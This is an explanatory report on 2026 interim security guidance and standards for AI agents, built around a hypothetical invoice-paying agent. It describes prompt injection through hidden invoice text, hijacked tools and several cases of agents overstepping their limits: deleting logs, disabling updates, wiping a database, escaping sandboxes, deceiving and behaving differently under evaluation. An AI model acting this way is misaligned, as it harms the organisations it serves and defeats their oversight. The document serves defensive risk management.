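# Acting on interim security guidance for AI agents before evaluation methods and standards are settled

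## What is missing when an organisation acts on interim guidance?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human involvement between decision and action. Organisations can use agents to sort customer requests, install software patches and handle purchases, among other jobs. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on adopting agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the "joint guidance"). The agencies recommend many safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that make harm from an agent less likely or less severe. They also say that many methods for testing agents' security are still evolving and that the relevant standards are immature.

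Advice of this kind is interim guidance, which its authors issue for use now and expect to change as evidence and standards arrive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published further advice on agents on 20 August 2026 and called it interim. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Until then, an organisation that follows the advice has no dependable way to find out whether it worked.

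### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

A firm might connect an agent to its accounts mailbox, purchase records and bank, and instruct it to pay valid invoices before they fall due. The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When an invoice arrives, the software around the model copies the email into the model's prompt (the text the model works from), next to the firm's instructions. The model requests the matching purchase order. The software runs that request through a tool, which is any program the model can call, and adds the result to the prompt. The amounts agree, so the model requests a payment, and a second tool sends the money. Finally, the agent records the supplier's bank account in its memory, a store that lasts from one task to the next, and it will read and rely on that note next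 month.

The official US definition fits this example. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other federal bodies, defines "SI agents" as systems that receive information, interact with an environment and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write instead of "AI", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

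A chatbot can make the same mistakes as an agent, but the effects usually stop sooner. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a standalone model end at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. A chatbot that misreads an invoice writes a wrong sentence, which a clerk may catch, whereas an agent's wrong output is the payment order itself. A bad decision can also alter the agent's memory or an outside system that the agent later observes and builds on. If the agent saves the wrong account number for a supplier in its notes, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. People may also have little time to step in. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that an agent wiped the production database of the start-up PocketOS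 in nine seconds.

This can all happen without an attacker. An agent told to avoid late fees might pay bills that the firm is disputing. The joint guidance gives a similar hypothetical example of an agent that maximises a system's uptime by disabling its security updates. NIST has a separate category, the "SI control incident", for significant actions outside an agent's limits that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

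### Attack, access and undoing

Suppose a stranger emails an invoice with an instruction to send the money to a different account, written in white text on a white background. A clerk would not see the instruction, but an AI agent would read it and might act on it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes.

Prompt injection exploits the way language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent that attack by sending the form's contents to the database in a way that it can never treat as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's invoice as one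 run of text, and predicts what should follow from all of it. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give their instructions priority or by marking the untrusted text, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way programmers could eliminate SQL injection. David C therefore advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

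Much of the work on impact falls under least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invoice agent could read only one mailbox. It could pay suppliers on an approved list, up to a set amount, but could not edit the list. Its access to the bank would expire when the day's payments were done. The joint guidance includes an invented example of the opposite, in which a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step.

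David C also passes on a stricter rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. No firm would let a random correspondent operate its payment system, so under this rule a model that reads mail from random correspondents should not operate it either. This rules out the invoice agent as described above. The firm would have to split the job. The model could read the email and fill in an invoice number and an amount, and conventional software could then check both against the purchase order and pay only the account already on file. A hidden instruction might still corrupt the two fields, but it could not redirect the money to another account.

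Reversibility is how completely, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action, and it varies widely across the agent's tasks. A clerk can delete a draft reply at no cost. An altered supplier record is easy to restore if the firm kept a copy and notices the change. Recovering a bank transfer depends on the receiving bank and on whether the money is still there, and nobody can recall an email that has disclosed a customer's details. The firm can make some actions easier to reverse. For example, if it holds every payment for a day before release, it can cancel a wrong one, though all payments then go out a day later. The six agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would be expensive.

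Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. For the invoice agent, testers would build a copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money in it, and send it doctored invoices, forged correspondence and attachments with hidden instructions. NIST recommends that both humans and AI systems attack an agent's controls before anyone relies on them. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

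### Guidance, evaluation and standards

Guidance, evaluations and standards do different jobs, although people often group them together as "best practice". Guidance is advice on what to do. An evaluation is a structured test of what an agent does, including under attack, and an organisation uses it to find out whether following the advice worked. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed and that an assessor can use to judge a system or an organisation.

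In the invoice example, "limit the agent's access" is guidance. Sending the agent 300 doctored invoices and finding that it paid six is an evaluation. The firm still does not know whether six in 300 is good enough for a system that moves money. A standard could settle that by setting a limit. The firm also does not know whether another tester's 300 invoices would have produced sixty payments. That depends on whether the evaluation has been validated, meaning someone has shown that it measures what it is meant to measure and predicts behaviour in real use.

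Electrical safety has had all three for a long time. Wiring rules cover how to earth metal parts, size cables and fit protective devices. When the work is done, the electrician switches off the supply, applies 500 volts between the live conductors and earth, and measures the resistance of the insulation. The international standard for low-voltage installations, IEC 60364, sets the minimum for an ordinary mains circuit at one megohm. The reading can be trusted because it has a known physical connection with the hazard. Poor insulation lets current escape to where it can shock someone or start a fire. A second electrician with a calibrated meter should get much the same figure, and the current does not adapt to evade the test. So a buyer or an insurer can rely on the certificate without knowing who did the wiring. Faults and fires still happen, but the owner knows what the test covered and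 what counted as a pass.

Security guidance for AI agents has come out before evaluation methods and standards are settled. Evaluations exist, but the agencies that issued the joint guidance warn that the results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

Some standards do exist. David C links the NCSC's advice to baseline security requirements for AI systems from ETSI, a European standards body. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body, has begun to accredit companies that test AI systems. This accreditation establishes that the tester is competent, but it does not specify how well an agent must perform. Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is to produce voluntary guidelines that will inform industry-led standards. NIST has also published ten principles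 for managing the identity and permissions of agents. According to Biometric Update, it acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them.

The lack of settled evaluation methods does more damage than the lack of settled standards, because it weakens both the guidance and the standards. Without a trustworthy test, nobody can say which of the recommended safeguards help most, and a standard written today could certify that a firm had taken certain measures but hardly that they were effective. Experience in the field might eventually fill the gap, as accident records have in older industries, but it has not done so yet. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations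 that use detailed technical frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. Koyejo considers the field too young for such a comparison.

### The decision that remains

The firm with the invoices has to choose before these gaps close, because carrying on without an agent is also a choice. If it deploys one, it has to decide which safeguards to use and how much autonomy to allow. According to Turner's summary in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's interim advice distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves beforehand, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy they need, and how much risk they will accept, before they pick controls. This is sensible, but an organisation needs some idea of how large the risk is before it can decide how much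 to accept.

Suppose the firm receives two doctored invoices a month, and each one that fools the agent costs the firm £2,000, the bank's cap on the agent's payments. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the expected loss is £40 a month. If one in two succeeds, it is £2,000. An agent that saves £1,000 a month in clerks' time is worth using in the first case but not in the second, and the firm cannot tell with any confidence which case it is in. It can set the cap and estimate the savings from its payroll, but the success rate depends on attackers who adapt, and the number of attempts may rise once attackers learn that an agent is paying the bills. Lowering the cap to £200 would limit the loss to £400 a month even if both attacks succeeded, but clerks would then have to handle every larger invoice, which would remove much of the saving.

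If this firm waits, it loses clerks' hours. Those who defend networks may lose more by waiting. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that attacks using AI will grow while defensive agents may struggle to keep up. He also wants more research into how to prove that actions classed as low-risk are in fact low-risk, so even a cautious start with harmless tasks rests partly on judgement. An official decision to wait also does not stop people in an organisation from using AI. In an industry briefing described by Help Net Security, one in five organisations reported a breach linked to unauthorised AI use.

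An organisation therefore has to choose safeguards and a degree of autonomy now, without a good measure of the risk that will remain, and both acting and waiting have disadvantages. The six agencies say that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies do not say when they expect that maturity, or how much efficiency an organisation should be ready to give up in the meantime.

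## What does the 2026 joint guidance ask organisations to do?

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is about 30 pages long and contains 108 recommendations for building and running AI agents. The partners are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it mainly concerns agents that rely on large language models.

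The guidance is entirely advisory. The agencies describe the material as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in an update on Mondaq that the document lacks the force of law but may influence what regulators come to expect.

The agencies regard agent security as part of ordinary cyber security because an agent is still software on a network. They want organisations to manage it within their existing security frameworks, which CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* identifies as the central message. An appendix to the guidance lists 18 measures to put in place before introducing any agent. Most would be familiar to a security team with no experience of agents. They include replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire, managing the risks of third-party software, and rehearsing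 the response to an incident.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies begin with privilege risks because an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whether or not its owner intended it. A calendar bot has excessive privilege, for example, if it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. An attacker who takes over an agent, or steals the keys it uses to identify itself, gains the agent's access. Someone with few rights may also be able to ask a more powerful agent to do what they cannot do themselves, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem.

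Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. A typical mistake is to check permissions only at start-up. In the agencies' example, an agent that handles customer support tickets includes a scheduling component from another company. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. This agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

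Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way their developers did not foresee, misread an ambiguous instruction or follow a malicious one. They also cover deception, since some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to update every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the updates and deletes the logs. It could delete them only because it had broad write access to the file system, so this is also a privilege failure. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if the agent did not recognise the request as malicious.

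Structural risks grow with the number of connections between agents, tools and outside services, because one component's error becomes another's input. For example, several agents might pass an ambiguous task back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources, and then accept one another's invented results as true. Agents also choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate one's.

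The accountability risk is that when such a system fails, its owner may be unable to work out why. The same prompt can lead to different actions each time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure, and the logs can be enormous and repetitive. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third sends the money, it may be hard to tell which one caused a wrong payment.

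### From design to daily operation

The agencies first ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. For repetitive work, they suggest considering all the options, including reducing or abolishing processes of little value. The NCSC's summary of the guidance, reprinted by New Business, likewise suggests simplifying a process, removing it or automating it in a less risky way. The firm with the invoices could ask its suppliers to submit them through a web form with fixed fields. Conventional software could then match each invoice to a purchase order, so no language model would have to read emails from outside the firm.

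For organisations that still want an agent, the guidance makes recommendations for four phases of the agent's life. The 14 for the design phase are mainly for developers, and the most important concern identity and control. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, tied in a registry to the roles it may perform, and other systems should refuse any unlisted agent. This lets an organisation see which agent did what and cut one off without stopping the rest. Developers should also build in points where a person can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse the agent's work, and set fixed limits on its planning so that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself.

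The guidance makes 34 recommendations to developers and vendors for the development phase, 13 of them on training, evaluation and red-teaming. The agencies want agents evaluated at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents. They suggest running the same prompt several times, because a single run may not reveal everything an agent can do. To limit damage, they also recommend that developers restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools, keep earlier versions of the system so that they can return to one that worked, and prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

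The agencies make 23 recommendations on deployment to vendors and to operators, the organisations that use agents. An operator should work out how an attacker might misuse the agent in its new surroundings, decide who is legally accountable for it, and test a plan for containing it. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The operator should also isolate agents from one another and deny them write access to their own logs. In the patching example, the same restriction on firewall logs would have protected the evidence.

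Operation has the most recommendations, with 37. Fourteen concern monitoring and auditing, and ten concern privileges and authentication. An operator should issue credentials for a powerful action only when the agent needs them, and verify the agent's identity and authority again at each request. System designers or operators must decide which actions need a person's prior approval. If agents decided this, a manipulated one could classify a harmful action as harmless and avoid the check. Approval takes people's time, and the agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than humans can monitor them.

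### Planning for failure

The agencies ask organisations, in the interim, to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, and to plan as though the agent will at some point do the wrong thing.

For the invoice firm, resilience would mean clerks could take over the queue on the day the agent failed. The firm could make payments reversible by holding them for a day, as described above, and contain the risk by keeping the agent away from payroll and the list of approved suppliers. Each of these measures reduces the saving that made the agent attractive. For instance, clerks who can take over must stay in practice, so the firm cannot move all of them to other work.

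The agencies also recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and autonomy in steps, so that operators learn its limits while its mistakes can still do little harm. They want operators to be able to reverse a step when the agent fails.

### Low-risk tasks in critical systems

In their introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They open it by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

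These statements are compatible if a critical sector can include low-risk tasks. A water company is critical infrastructure, but an agent that summarises its maintenance reports doesn't need any control over the pumps. This explanation is incomplete, because a task that supports a mission-critical capability is rarely low-risk. Many of the recommendations would also be unnecessary if every organisation followed the restriction. For example, the agencies recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and a person's approval, and that organisations place high-risk agents in separate domains. The agencies seem to be writing both for organisations that haven't started using agents and for those that have already gone further than the guidance advises. They don't specify whether the second group should withdraw its agents or add more safeguards.

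The introduction restricts organisations to low-risk tasks "only", whereas the conclusion has them "beginning with" such tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, still has "only", so the word was not a slip in the first edition. A cautious reader could treat low-risk work as the limit for now and the later steps as a plan for when evaluations improve, but the agencies do not offer this interpretation.

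The 2026 joint guidance does not define "low-risk". The closest it comes is recommending that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its patching example shows why the name of a task is a poor guide to its risk. Installing updates is routine, but an agent with write access to every file can do much more. An organisation therefore has to classify everything the agent's access would allow, including actions nobody intends it to take.

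The NCSC has since produced a framework for estimating how risky automated actions are in cyber defence. According to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions often advise a person rather than affect a system directly. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, wants more research into proving that such ratings are correct, and gives traffic analysis as an example. AI might help an organisation show conclusively, from its traffic logs, that it knows every route by which clients connect. Without that proof, a defensive agent that blocked an apparently unused route might cut off customers.

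### Relying on evaluations that the agencies do not trust

The second tension is that operators are supposed to widen an agent's access in steps, based on evaluation results that the agencies themselves do not consider reliable. The agencies recommend using "continuous evaluation" to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. But they also warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can hide critical security issues and make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

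The same difficulty affects other recommendations. For example, the agencies want operators to test regularly whether an agent can get past its safeguards and to use the results to validate those safeguards, but a poor test would make that validation unreliable.

Many of the recommendations do not have this problem. Suppose the invoice firm tells its bank to refuse payments to any account outside an approved list. A tester can log in with the agent's credentials, try to pay another account, and see whether the bank refuses. The wording of the supplier's email does not affect the result. A filter meant to detect malicious instructions in emails cannot be tested as conclusively. The table sorts the main recommendations in the joint guidance by whether they allow a conclusive test.

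| Recommendation | What the organisation has to find out | Dependence on agent evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions, expiring credentials, approved tools | Whether other systems refuse a forbidden request | Low |
| Isolation, rate limits, logs the agent cannot alter | Whether the barriers have gaps | Low, but higher for agents skilled at finding gaps |
| Return to an earlier version, human fallback | Whether recovery works in a drill | Low |
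| Human approval of high-impact actions | Whether the list of such actions is complete and reviewers notice errors | Moderate |
| Prompt-injection filters, anomaly detection, a second agent that checks tasks | How many attacks they miss, including new ones | High |
| Training the agent to resist attacks | Whether the resistance carries over to real use | High |
| Increasing autonomy after good results | Whether those results predict behaviour with greater access | High |

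The recommendations with low dependence are mostly those that support containment and reversibility, so the agencies' interim rule makes sense. These measures still need testing, because a firm can misconfigure a permission or leave a gap in a barrier. In its interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC warned that agents may find such weaknesses and escape from a sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The NCSC also told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework.

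An organisation can reduce the conflict over widening access by also asking, at each step, what the agent could do with the new permissions if the evaluation is wrong. Raising the invoice agent's payment cap from £200 to £2,000 multiplies the possible loss from each fraudulent payment by ten, however well the agent performed in tests. A firm can rely on a weak evaluation if it could absorb the larger loss. Otherwise, good test results are a poor reason to raise the cap. The agencies do not connect their interim rule to the decision to widen access in this way, but the two are compatible.

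### Reception

The joint guidance is hard to apply because it is long and does not rank its recommendations. Mayer Brown counts over 100, which the agencies sort by phase and topic. "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum" appears in the same kind of list, with the same apparent weight, as advice to save storage space when keeping logs. An organisation that can afford only ten measures therefore gets little help in choosing them.

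Few organisations need all 108 recommendations. The agencies aim the 48 on design and development mainly at those who build and sell agents, though a buyer can use them as questions for the vendor. An organisation with a single agent can ignore the advice on how agents should authenticate one another. There are also shorter official lists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarised the guidance as incremental deployment on low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management, human oversight and alignment with existing frameworks. The NCSC's summary has eight practical steps. Both lists of controls start with restricting the agent's access, although neither agency presents its list as a ranking. In October, CISA, the NSA and NIST issued ten practices for handling incidents, but the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*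 notes that they are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

The agencies lacked the evidence to rank the measures by effectiveness, but they could still have marked the ones every operator should adopt first, as they did for general security measures in the appendix.

Another complaint, made in Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, is that the agencies identify the problem without showing how to solve it. Forrester, an analyst firm, reads the agencies' remarks on evaluation as an admission that general guidance has limits. It presents AEGIS, its own framework of 39 controls, as filling the gap because the controls correspond to established frameworks and laws. The article ends by inviting clients to book a session about AEGIS. That correspondence may help a company organise its work, but Forrester's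 clients still need the same evaluations as everyone else to find out whether a control stops an attack.

Larry Kovalsky argues that few US federal agencies can do what the guidance asks. He is a director at Netskope, a security company that sells tools for monitoring and controlling network access, and his proposed remedy includes continuously mapping what agents can reach and being able to restrict it. Netskope also sponsored the survey he relies on, in which the research firm Market Connections questioned 275 federal IT and security leaders in May 2026. Only 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility into the interfaces that agents use to operate other software. While 78 per cent agreed that "zero trust" systems, which verify each request even when it comes from inside the network, should cover AI agents, 11 per cent had fully integrated AI into theirs.

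Kovalsky overstates the status of this voluntary guidance by calling knowledge of what an agent can reach a "named federal security requirement". The survey also dates from the month the guidance appeared, so it describes where agencies started and cannot show that they tried to follow the advice and failed.

According to the NCSC's summary, an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain is "not ready for deployment". On this view, an organisation that cannot list what an agent could reach has learned that the agent is not ready before any harm occurs. It can wait, or it can limit the agent's access until the list is easy to write, for example by letting it read one mailbox and do nothing else.

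This reply helps less where agents are already in use. Kovalsky says their access grows after approval because agents inherit the permissions of systems they connect to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access. The agencies recognise the same danger and recommend regularly auditing changes in privilege and periodically checking the registry against the agents actually running. An organisation with dozens of agents and no registry would first have to find them all, and might have to suspend some useful ones while it worked out what they could access.

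## Which standards exist, and is any of the guidance binding?

An organisation that wants to hold its AI agent to a standard in December 2026 can choose among several published frameworks and a growing number of US drafts. None includes a test that would establish that an agent is secure, and nearly all are voluntary. A voluntary document can still become binding if a contract or regulation requires it, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

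### Standards and frameworks already published

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its performance, and an independent body can audit it and issue a certificate. At the firm with the invoices, an auditor would look for a risk assessment of the agent and a person responsible for it. The auditor would not test the agent with doctored invoices, so the firm could be certified even if its agent pays six out of 300 of them.

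ETSI EN 304 223, the European standard with the baseline requirements that the NCSC's advice refers to, deals more with the technology. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and grew out of a UK government code of practice. The standard limits a system's permissions on other systems to those its function needs, a requirement that matters especially for agents and that an assessor can check. But it applies to AI systems in general, including those that take no actions, and does not include a set of attacks that an agent must withstand.

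The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first risk on the list is the hijacking of an agent's goal, for example by prompt injection, and the others include misuse of tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to the next. OWASP also recommends safeguards, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes one of them, an "Intent Gate" that checks each tool request against the agent's permissions before the tool runs. A security team with little time may find ten ranked risks easier to use than the 108 unranked recommendations in the joint guidance. However, OWASP ranks only the risks, not the safeguards, and the list is not a test that an organisation can pass or fail.

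Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users understand their responsibilities. The framework is also voluntary and includes no test.

Organisations that already use the CIS Controls, a widely adopted list of general security measures, can use an April 2026 companion guide for agents instead of starting again with another framework. The Center for Internet Security wrote it with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. The guide covers safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and access to company systems. Astrix and Cequence sell security products in this area, so they have a commercial interest in what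 the guide recommends.

These documents overlap but don't add up to a complete standard. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, describes each existing AI security framework as covering one part of the work, and has co-written a grid for finding the gaps between them. The invoice firm could use ISO/IEC 42001 to decide who is responsible, ETSI's requirements to check the agent's permissions and OWASP's list to think about attacks. It would still have to set its own limit on how many successful attacks it will accept.

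### Drafts and plans from NIST

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. To help industry write the standards, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps. One stated aim of the initiative is to secure US dominance in the technology. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the work to cover security controls, agents' identities, communication between agents from different vendors, and methods of testing and assurance.

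The most practical result may be a set of "control overlays". NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An organisation starts with a baseline set of controls, chosen according to how serious a failure would be, and an overlay adapts that set to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. For example, SP 800-53 already includes least privilege, and an overlay for agents could specify what that means for a program that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between tasks.

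An overlay would also be easier to assess than general advice, because NIST publishes procedures for checking each control in SP 800-53. An assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the mechanism. These checks still would not measure how often a new form of prompt injection gets past the model.

The overlays for agents do not exist yet. NIST released its concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases". The update announced a new name for the project, to comply with the order on the term "super intelligence", but did not announce a draft for either kind of agent system.

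At the end of January 2026, NIST also released draft advice on evaluation with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can run and score. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that NIST considers these benchmarks most useful when the tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful when conditions change or people take part. An attacker who rewrites an email after each failure changes the conditions, so good benchmarking practice will only partly help the invoice firm.

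NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a newer draft numbered SP 2400-801, is open for comment from 24 November until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when an AI system helps them. Evaluators often measure it to find out whether a model would make a harmful task easier, which matters to developers deciding whether to release the model. The invoice firm needs to know whether a stranger can turn its agent against it, and an uplift study does not measure that.

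Two other NIST projects may help organisations sooner. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cyber security framework to AI, and its December 2025 preliminary draft gives each desired outcome a priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. NIST also plans a detailed practice guide to follow its ten principles on agent identity, Biometric Update reports.

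The table lists the main documents. A "test of compliance" here means an agreed way to decide whether an organisation or an agent has met the requirements.

| Document and issuer | Status | What it covers for agents | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, six cyber agencies | Published May 2026; voluntary | Design, development, deployment and operation | None |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | Published December 2025; voluntary | Ten ranked risks, with safeguards | None |
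| Framework for agentic AI, Singapore | Published January 2026; voluntary | Risk limits, accountability, controls, users | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final, 2023; voluntary | How the organisation manages AI of any kind | Audit and certificate for the organisation |
| EN 304 223, ETSI | Final European standard; voluntary | Baseline security for AI systems in general | Requirements an assessor can check, but no pass mark under attack |
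| SP 800-53 overlays for agents, NIST | Planned; no draft | Controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Could use existing procedures for checking controls |
| Cyber AI Profile, NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025; voluntary | Priorities for securing AI and defending with it | None |
| AI 800-2 on benchmarks, NIST | Initial public draft, January 2026; voluntary | How to run and report automated tests of language models | None; advice for evaluators |
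| SP 2400-801 on uplift, NIST | Initial public draft, November 2026; voluntary | How much AI increases what people can do | None; advice for evaluators |
| AI Act, European Union | Binding; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Agents in high-risk uses, such as hiring | Conformity assessment, with standards unfinished |

### How much the frameworks cover

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 security and governance frameworks deal with systems of several agents. They published the comparison in March 2026 in response to a NIST request for information on agent security. OWASP's framework covered the most threats, about 65 per cent of those on their list.

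To build the list, they first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. They then asked a generative AI model to find threats in each part and explain why each differed from threats to a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a specialist in agentic AI reviewed for plausibility. The final list has 193 items in nine categories. For each item, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

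"Coverage" is the share of items on which a framework scored at least 2. OWASP covered 126 of the 193 items (65.3 per cent), but most of that coverage is indirect, as it scored 3 on only 28 items (14.5 per cent of the total). A toolkit from the US Department of Defense and a framework called ATFAA-SHIELD came next, with 62.2 per cent each. No framework reached an average score of 2, the minimum Nguyen and colleagues expected.

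The percentages are a poor guide to which framework offers more protection, because general statements about monitoring and supervision can relate to many threats without giving an engineer a way to stop any of them. An accountability framework that the US Government Accountability Office wrote for auditors in 2021 has no specific technical controls, yet it covers 40.9 per cent of the items. It scored exactly 2 on 79 items, and the percentage counts a 2 the same as a 3.

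The weighting is also a problem, because injection attacks make up only seven of the 193 items. A framework with complete remedies for all seven would gain less than four percentage points. Data leakage has 34 items, some of them highly specialised. Every framework scored 1 on five items, and one of these is a catch-all heading, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which it's hard to imagine any framework addressing directly. The list also deliberately leaves out threats that a single model already faces. An organisation with one agent could follow a high-scoring framework and find that much of what earned the score was irrelevant to its system.

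Nguyen and colleagues also understate the frameworks' coverage in the abstract, where they write that no framework covers most of any category. Their category scores contradict this. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 identity and provenance items, which is possible only if at least 11 of them scored 2 or more.

The comparison is more useful for showing what the frameworks neglect. The weakest category is non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently when it receives the same request twice. The average score for it across all 16 frameworks is 1.231. Most of them assume more predictable software, so an organisation should not expect any of them to settle how many times to repeat a test. The comparison omits the joint guidance, which came out too late, as well as ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI's standard and Singapore's framework. Its scores describe what is in the documents and don't show whether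 following them prevents incidents.

### How voluntary guidance acquires force

Procurement is the most direct way for guidance to become binding. Private companies may ignore SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, unless they want to sell to the US government. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that contractors must implement it under federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. If NIST finishes the overlays for agents, federal buyers could require those as well. Vendors would probably then sell much the same product, including the controls, to private customers.

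A private contract can also make voluntary guidance binding, though only between the companies that sign it. Suppose the invoice firm buys its agent from a vendor and the contract requires the vendor to follow the joint guidance. Many of the 108 recommendations are for someone other than the vendor, and the two companies could argue for months about whether the vendor had followed the rest. The firm would do better to write in specific duties that it can check or a court can rule on: the agent cannot change its own permissions, the vendor keeps earlier versions available, and the vendor reports a security incident within a day.

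Many contracts do not yet go this far. More than 400 people from government, industry and research attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. These terms matter more for agents because the model, the software around it and the tools may all come from different companies. If none of them has a duty to report a fault, the firm may not learn about it until it has lost money.

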